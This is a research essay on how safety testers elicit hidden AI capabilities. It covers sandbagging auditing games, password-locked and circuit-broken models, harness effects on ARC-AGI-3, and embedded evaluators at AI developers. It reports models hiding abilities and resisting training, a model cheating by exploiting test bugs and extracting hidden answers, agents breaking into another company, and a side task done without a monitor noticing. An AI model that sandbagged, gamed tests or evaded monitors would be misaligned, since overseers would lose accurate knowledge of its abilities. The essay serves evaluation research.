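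In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the locks harder to remove by also altering the model's internal workings, a technique called circuit breaking. Fine-tuning still recovered hidden abilities and was generally the most effective method they tried. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on the circuit-broken models.

### A team that did not know the answer

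In all these experiments, the researchers knew there was something to find. A real tester doesn't know this, and may give up sooner or spend her time on the wrong model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested people in this position in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The researchers, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, split into two small teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The blue team had to work out which models hid abilities, without knowing how many did or how the red team had trained them.

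The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80, in which it could also fine-tune the models. At the end of each phase, the team stated how confident it was that a model was hiding something, and the table gives these confidence levels.

| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Outcome |
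|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid abilities on most tests | 25% | 96% | Missed, then caught |
| Oak | Hid its ability at hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% | Caught, then missed |
| Maple | Hid nothing, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% | Wrongly suspected, then cleared |
| Baobab | Hid nothing, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% | Wrongly suspected throughout |
| Yew | Hid nothing; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% | Wrongly suspected throughout |

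The team therefore classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its percentages to meet the rules for winning, which required at least 90% for a guilty model and at most 50% for an innocent one.

After the first phase, the blue team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". This negative result came after weeks of combined effort by specialists, and it was wrong. The team then fine-tuned Cedar on one correct answer to a test question, and its score on that test rose above the score it had reached with the password.

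Skill at reading transcripts did not help much here, although it looked like a strong candidate for tacit knowledge in METR's and UK AISI's accounts of their work. The blue team found nothing odd in Cedar's transcripts, because the red team had trained Cedar to answer as a weaker model would. The blue team was suspicious of Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed. Small models do this, but the team had expected a more capable one. A colleague with better judgement might have avoided that mistake, but the game does not show who that would be.

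Prompting was also misleading. The team tried at least sixteen prompts, including Bible verses, to see which would raise a model's score by a suspicious amount. Some raised innocent models' scores more than Cedar's. One tool did give the right answer about Cedar. This was a probe, a simple program trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. But the team had seen probes give false alarms and did not trust this one enough to change its verdict.

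The blue team missed Oak in the second phase because it had no time to fine-tune Oak on the hacking tasks, and training on other subjects didn't bring the ability back. When the researchers tried the hacking tasks after the game, one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13 points, so much of the gain came either from correcting ordinary under-elicitation that the red team had not planted or from something the model learned from the example.

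The game was about catching deception, which is harder than measuring ability. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some innocent models, by around ten points on certain tests. These were false alarms for the blue team, but useful results for a tester who only wants to know how much a model can do. The exception was noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves in the example. A score near 100% on that test did not show that the model could play, so it violates the worked example's assumption that a model can't pass a test of an ability it lacks.

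### Which methods other people could repeat

If a procedure recovers a hidden ability no matter who runs it, testers have made that part of the skill explicit. Fine-tuning on a few correct examples comes closest to such a procedure. The blue team applied this method, taken from Greenblatt and colleagues' paper, to much larger models and different tests. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models trained to resist reinforcement learning did so, but that worked examples quickly recovered the hidden ability.

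These teams had some contact with one another. Taylor and colleagues thank Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, for comments and discussions. Nothing suggests that he had to explain the method, and the 2024 team had published its code. Still, because of this contact, Collins would not count this as a case of working from a document alone if he were as strict as he was about the TEA laser.

Results from anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to stop declining harmful requests, have been harder to reproduce. In at least two earlier studies, it also restored hidden abilities, but the blue team got no improvement from it on any model, even after trying other settings once the game was over. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this is because earlier researchers often used training requests that closely resembled the test questions, whereas the blue team did not. If so, the resemblance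 is like the short electrical lead in the TEA laser, a feature that mattered more than a reader of the method would have guessed. Now that Taylor and colleagues have pointed it out, anyone can copy it, so it would be relational knowledge in Collins's scheme.

A method that works on one model can also fail on another. Adding random noise to a model's internal numbers sometimes disrupts whatever is holding it back. On models that had only been told to underperform, the best noisy version typically scored about twice as high as the original. On the auditing game's locked models, the average gain was about 9% on tests where they were hiding ability and 4% on tests where they weren't. A tester who had learned to rely on noise from the first kind of model would have had little warning that it would help so much less on the second.

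Some recent work tries to replace trial and error with a rule. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, built 48 locked models of four kinds from three open models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, about thirty in these cases. Tan and colleagues tried to restore the hidden ability by editing the internal activity at just one layer, without retraining anything. They measured success as

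R = (edited score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

so that 0 means the edit did nothing and 1 means it recovered everything. A model that scores 30% when locked, 80% when unlocked and 78% after the edit has an R of 0.96, which was the median outcome for three of the four kinds of lock. The edit worked in 28 of those 33 models.

Success depended on choosing the right layer to edit. Editing many layers at once did worse than editing the best single one in 11 of the 33 models, so a tester can't rely on editing many layers to avoid having to find the best one. Tan and colleagues could predict the best layer fairly well (correlation 0.84) from where the signal to underperform was strongest. A rule like this lets testers choose a layer by measurement, where they might otherwise have relied on an expert's hunch. No single-layer edit worked on the 15 circuit-broken models, so the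 rule didn't help with them, but a second method, which replayed stored traces of a password inside the model, restored them completely.

Neither method is ready for a real test, because both start from the model's unlocked behaviour, and a tester who could see that would have no need to elicit anything. For the single-layer edit, the researchers compared the model's locked and unlocked states on 40 questions. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which tries a similar edit on five kinds of planted limit, needs the same comparison. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids this problem by writing the first words of the answer for the model. This recovers only part of the ability, but it gives the researchers something to compare with the locked state without using the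 password.

### Good tools in the wrong hands

How well even a reliable tool works may depend on who uses it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent look for them with various tools. The results bear only indirectly on people who test for abilities, because the investigator was an AI and was looking for behaviours. But the researchers could use the same investigator while changing the tools, and run it 16 times on each model.

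Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Some tools that produced good clues when the researchers tested them separately did not help the agent identify the behaviour more often. The agent used them too little, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. A tester who receives a developer's software without advice on using it could have the same difficulties.

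More software solved part of the problem. One tool lets the model continue raw text outside its usual chat format. The agent did no better than before with the plain version of this tool, but its success rate rose to 58% when a second model wrote many varied openings for the text and returned all the results. Choosing what to try had been part of the skill, and the researchers had put some of it into a program. The gain largely disappeared on the models with the most thoroughly hidden behaviours, so the program replaced the skill only on the easier cases.

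### Nobody has compared the testers

None of these experiments gave the same locked models to several human teams to see whether some recovered more than others, and no such study of capabilities seems to have been published. The auditing game had one blue team. Its membership changed between a practice round and the final game, but the models became much harder at the same time, so the worse result in the final game isn't evidence about the people's skill. In the nearest case, a 2025 exercise run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective in the same model. The exercise didn't test capabilities, and the team that failed had less access to the model than the others.

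The experiments show that elicitation methods differ enormously in effectiveness and that a written method can work for a new team. They leave open the central question about tacit skill, which is how much the results of two teams with the same methods, access and time would differ, and whether experience at a developer would make a team better at elicitation.

A comparison would need more planted models than the auditing game had. The blue team caught one of two guilty models in each phase, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for its true success rate. With ten planted models, a team that finds half of all hidden abilities would find at least nine only about 1% of the time, while a team that finds 90% would do so about 74% of the time. To separate written knowledge from the effect of contact, researchers could give some teams only the published instructions and let others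 also question the people who wrote them. They would have to keep the teams from sharing information, and Taylor and colleagues found even one blind exercise hard to organise.

### Planted limits and natural ones

All of this assumes that recovering a deliberately hidden ability is like eliciting one that nobody has hidden. The deliberately hidden ability is probably easier to recover. A password lock may depend on one simple rule inside the model, whereas an ability that nobody hid might fail to appear for many reasons at once. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the ability easier to elicit than one that training had neglected. When they locked small models from the beginning of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though still not many.

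Sometimes a method works only because of how the researchers limited the model. A forum post, *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, describes models that underperformed because they were following standing instructions to do so. Further training restored their performance only by making them worse at following standing instructions in general. The same training would not help a model held back by a clumsy prompt. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue more generally that when a model is trivial to unlock, a method's success shows that the limit was weak rather than that the method is strong.

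In other ways, planted limits are harder to find than ordinary prompting mistakes. The red team in the auditing game was trying to fool people, whereas nobody designs an ordinary prompting mistake to be hard to spot. An agent that stops to wait for approval leaves obvious evidence in the transcript, but Cedar left none, so a team that failed to catch Cedar might still be very good at finding ordinary mistakes.

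I think the bigger problem is that the two tasks require different skills. Much natural under-elicitation comes from missing tools or a poor scaffold, and Greenblatt and colleagues say that password-locked models don't measure what better tools would add. These models also give a tester little chance to show whether she can tell a bug in her software from a real failure, or knows when more work would help. METR's guidelines left those steps most to judgement. Researchers could test these skills more directly by planting faults in the scaffold instead of the model and counting how many each team finds and repairs.

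Until someone does this, a success rate measured on planted limits is a poor substitute for s in the worked example. A team that recovers nine out of ten locked abilities might find only half of those hidden by a bad scaffold. The chance that it has missed something would then be 18%, not the 4% calculated from its record.

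## Different teams and different tools testing the same model

Different teams have often tested the same ordinary model, and sometimes one team has tested it with two sets of tools, but nobody has yet given several human teams the same locked models. Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, but when two sound tests of one ability give different scores, the lower score must understate the ability by at least the difference. The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because the testers usually differed in access, money and information as well as in skill.

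### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction) so the model can keep working.

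| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
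| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from about 36 to 80 points. A tester who happened to choose the Standard harness and low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could reach 99.9%. A bigger budget can't explain the higher scores, because every run with the adapter cost less than the Standard run at the same effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to none in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, so more reasoning can't explain them either.

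This is a case of black-boxing, because OpenAI's know-how reached ARC Prize as software, and ARC Prize could get the higher score without learning how OpenAI's engineers had built the features. The gap doesn't show that tacit skill was involved. Nor does it show that ARC Prize was bad at elicitation, since it chose a plain interface on purpose. ARC Prize treats one harness as a measure of how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the tools its maker provides. Someone testing for dangerous abilities should care more about the second measure, since people who misuse the model can have those tools too.

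The adapter has a drawback for anyone who learns by reading transcripts. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning the adapter preserves, so a tester who switches to it may get a better score but have less idea how the model achieved it.

TNW found that many reports, including its own, had mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

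### How OpenAI found the two settings

OpenAI had discovered the problem that summer, when its staff were puzzled by Sol's score of 7.8%, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recounts that they examined some of Sol's attempts and saw it spend a long time on each action without making much progress. The official harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

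The staff switched on retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Both settings were available to OpenAI's customers, and the company already used them in its own products. Its staff had good reasons to suspect the harness. They expected more from the model and knew it had been able to keep its reasoning during training. In Collins's terms, this looks like mismatched salience. Once OpenAI had explained the problem, its advice to other users fit in three short lines.

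OpenAI benefits from a higher score, so its account deserves some caution. But ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the main point, because they show a large effect from the same two features in tests that OpenAI did not run.

An outside team claims an even larger gain on another company's model. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, say that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. But they were testing their own product, and the two scores are comparable only if both come from the same games. The official score comes from games that ARC Prize does not publish, and a team that develops its harness on the public games can fit it to those games.

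### Two developers test each other's models

Experienced staff at AI developers can also have trouble with an unfamiliar model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Most of the tests measured how the models tend to behave, such as whether they flatter users, and only a few measured ability. The tests are still useful here because the testers were specialists with first-rate resources.

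Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They ran OpenAI's models in a simple scaffold they had built and optimised for Claude. It put requests to use a tool into the text of the conversation, whereas OpenAI's models normally use a separate mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by saying they would use a tool and then stopping. The team attributes these errors to its scaffold.

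In one test that did involve ability, an agent had to complete a harmless task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, which would seem to make them more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their software, which did not keep a model's hidden reasoning between turns.

OpenAI reported the same fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness eleven months later. By then the weakness was public, and Anthropic's staff had understood it well enough to warn readers about it. They hadn't fixed it because they lacked the infrastructure and wanted to use their existing tools with few changes. This is closer to the economists' explanation, that people often leave a known problem alone because solving it takes too much work, than to any theory about tacit skill.

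One of OpenAI's tests used conversations that people had devised to make other models break their instructions, and replayed them to Claude word for word. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks better than OpenAI's o3 did. OpenAI (2025) says it expected this, because the attacks were aimed at its own models. To find out how easily someone could mislead Claude, a tester would have had to develop new attacks by trying them on Claude. OpenAI also found that its automated grader had made mistakes. After OpenAI allowed for these mistakes, Claude models did as well as o3 in one scenario.

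Both companies said they declined to make precise comparisons because they knew their own models better. Bowman and colleagues wrote that such work often benefits from "expertise in using models that we are not especially familiar with". If that's right, part of what people learn at a developer applies mainly to that developer's models. An outside body that hires someone from Anthropic may gain less than it expects when it tests an OpenAI model.

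### Government institutes testing together

Government institutes have also tested models jointly. One exercise by the International Network tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Another exercise, which the Network published in July 2025, covered agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or attack computer systems. Three members ran the computer-security part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

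These exercises have been meant to make the teams more alike rather than to compare them. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants' stated aim is to align their approaches. To learn which institute elicits the most from a model, the Network would have to give each one the same budget and access, let it work in its own way, and compare the scores.

The joint work has shown another way equally skilled testers can disagree. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026), which ran a further test of data leakage with its Korean counterpart, notes that automated and human graders may reach inconsistent results because they interpret the task and its context differently. For instance, an email containing a customer's address might be a leak or a normal part of the job, depending on who receives it.

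### When outsiders improve on the developer

Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists three main functions of outside assessment, including confirmation and robustness. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow, which can improve the developer's original score. In a robustness assessment, they apply their own methods and produce a second score.

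OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to see how dangerous a misuser could make it, and METR reviewed the method in 2025. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, according to METR (2025). One recommendation was to fine-tune the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. In response, OpenAI added a set of protocols into which it had another of its models insert errors.

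OpenAI had full control of its model and its training, yet it accepted advice on elicitation from outsiders. METR's founder had worked at OpenAI, but she left in 2022, and the advice probably drew more on what METR had learned since. The nine changes show that OpenAI found the recommendations useful, but not how much any of them raised the model's score. Measuring that would require comparing training with and without the change.

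Outsiders have also found security flaws that a developer's staff had missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities and eventually a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. Its team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but changed its mind after combining them with a technique for misleading AI agents. OpenAI credits the team's mix of specialities. This fits Sims's idea of transactional knowledge better than a story about one gifted tester. But finding flaws in a product differs from measuring a model's ability, and CAISI had early access, which most outsiders lack.

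### Differences that could explain a gap

The table lists the conditions of four of these tests, including one by METR in June 2026. The testers accessed the model through an API, which lets software send it requests, and did not report fine-tuning it themselves.

| Test | Testers | Access | Time or money | What the developer shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | The foundation that runs the benchmark | API; hidden reasoning preserved in one harness but not visible | About $17,300 to $49,800 a run | Its context-management features |
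| OpenAI models, 2025 | Anthropic staff | Public API with some filters relaxed; no use of private reasoning | June and early July | Its results, before publication |
| Claude models, 2025 | OpenAI staff | Public API with some safeguards relaxed | The same summer | Its results, before publication |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR, whose founder came from OpenAI | API, with the raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model | Not given | A harness guide, answers to a questionnaire and reports of incidents |

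No two rows differ in only one respect, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of having worked at a developer. For example, METR had a founder who had worked at OpenAI, but it also had access to raw reasoning, which Anthropic's testers did not have.

The rules for counting a success can matter more than any of this. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, meaning how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

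Two teams could therefore read the same transcripts and publish figures that differ by a factor of more than twenty. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It also thinks that prompts and task wording can influence how much a model cheats, so a different team might have written instructions that produced less cheating and a more robust result.

### How the know-how reaches outsiders

Of the ways to pass on elicitation know-how, shared software worked best in these cases. It gave ARC Prize a large gain within weeks, without anyone having to move. But a harness may contain assumptions about one company's models, as Anthropic's scaffold did, and users who don't know about them will blame the model when it fails.

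For the June test, OpenAI sent METR a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors" (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent). Outsiders could learn from such a guide which settings matter before a low score misleads them. But it helps only if the developer knows what outsiders get wrong, and OpenAI had to investigate one bad result before it saw that a harness was discarding its model's reasoning. METR doesn't report how much the guide changed its results.

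Visits let people ask about things that nobody thought to write down. METR's *Updates* records two three-week visits in 2026. In one, a METR employee tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In the other, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. Both times, the visitors had to learn how an unfamiliar system worked, and they found new vulnerabilities that the hosts had overlooked. Collins's comparison with anthropology applies here, because a stranger may notice what local people take for granted.

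Short visits limit what outside researchers can learn from a company's records, because skilled people need time to read them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated on OpenAI's premises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days, which two more invitations extended to six. They had so much material to read that they left much of it to AI agents, which in their view had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

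A team that hires someone from a developer gains everything that person knows, including what she couldn't explain. But hiring is the hardest route to assess, because none of these tests compares a team before and after such a hire. The cross-tests suggest that this knowledge may not apply to other companies' models, and the ARC-AGI-3 case shows that a company can publish some of the most valuable parts of it.

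### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised arrangements closer to long visits. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting independent evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the company they assess.

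METR's team of six came next, in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. METR is in the third, with similar publishing rights and employee-like access that excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. SecureBio, which also tested Astra for OpenAI, started in the first tier.

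OpenAI's four agreements in November cover shorter and narrower work. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and Transluce, which studies how well tests cover what they should, has six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and can set its own priorities and run elicitation experiments. The fourth firm, Goodfire, studies models' internal workings, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

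Most of this work concerns whether models act against their developers' wishes and whether anyone would notice, and little of it is about the most a model can do. An embedded team may learn a good deal about elicitation along the way, but its reports are unlikely to show how much, because they won't compare its results with those of an equally skilled outside team.

### What a host can leave out

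The British physicists who visited a laboratory with a working TEA laser could see the short lead and ask about it. An embedded evaluator can similarly watch how the staff run a model, see which failures they investigate, and question the person who wrote the scaffold. Collins found laser builders who deliberately answered every question but volunteered nothing. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk freely to METR's team, which addresses this problem.

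Mother Jones reports that, under OpenAI's terms, the company will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Zvi adds that the assessors have no access to Slack, the company's internal chat. This may matter more than it seems, because assessors who can only question selected staff will learn about the problems they already suspect. Reading the engineers' daily messages might reveal a fault that the engineers had spent a week on and the assessors had never heard of.

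Written reviews have the same limitation. When METR assessed one of Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic shared more than the laser laboratories usually did, but METR still had to think of the questions.

The British universities were guarded because they were competing with one another. Rivalry between AI developers similarly limits what testers may learn, even though the testers aren't competitors. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that the companies had discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

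The laser builders also had a different aim from evaluators. They wanted to make a laser, and their hosts lost little if they succeeded. An evaluator may find something that embarrasses her host, and she depends on the host for her next visit. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the test as formal oversight.

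The newer agreements give evaluators some protection that Collins's visitors didn't have. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, though, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These rights help when an evaluator knows that a company has withheld something, but not with the equivalent of the short lead, which she wouldn't know to ask about.

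Fear can also keep a host's staff from speaking openly to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an employee who isn't sure what she may tell an evaluator has a reason to say less. In its October proposal, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if employees trusted that the interviews were private.

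Finally, a laser builder could take what he had learned home to his own laboratory. METR's team at Anthropic can't freely share what it learns. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work, and METR (2026) sorts confidential information into levels, with the strictest level kept within a silo inside the organisation. These restrictions protect Anthropic's secrets and are probably a condition of the access. They also resemble the separation that kept Soviet advances from spreading between laboratories. The team's six members may become much better at eliciting Claude's abilities while METR's other testers learn only what the six are free to tell them.
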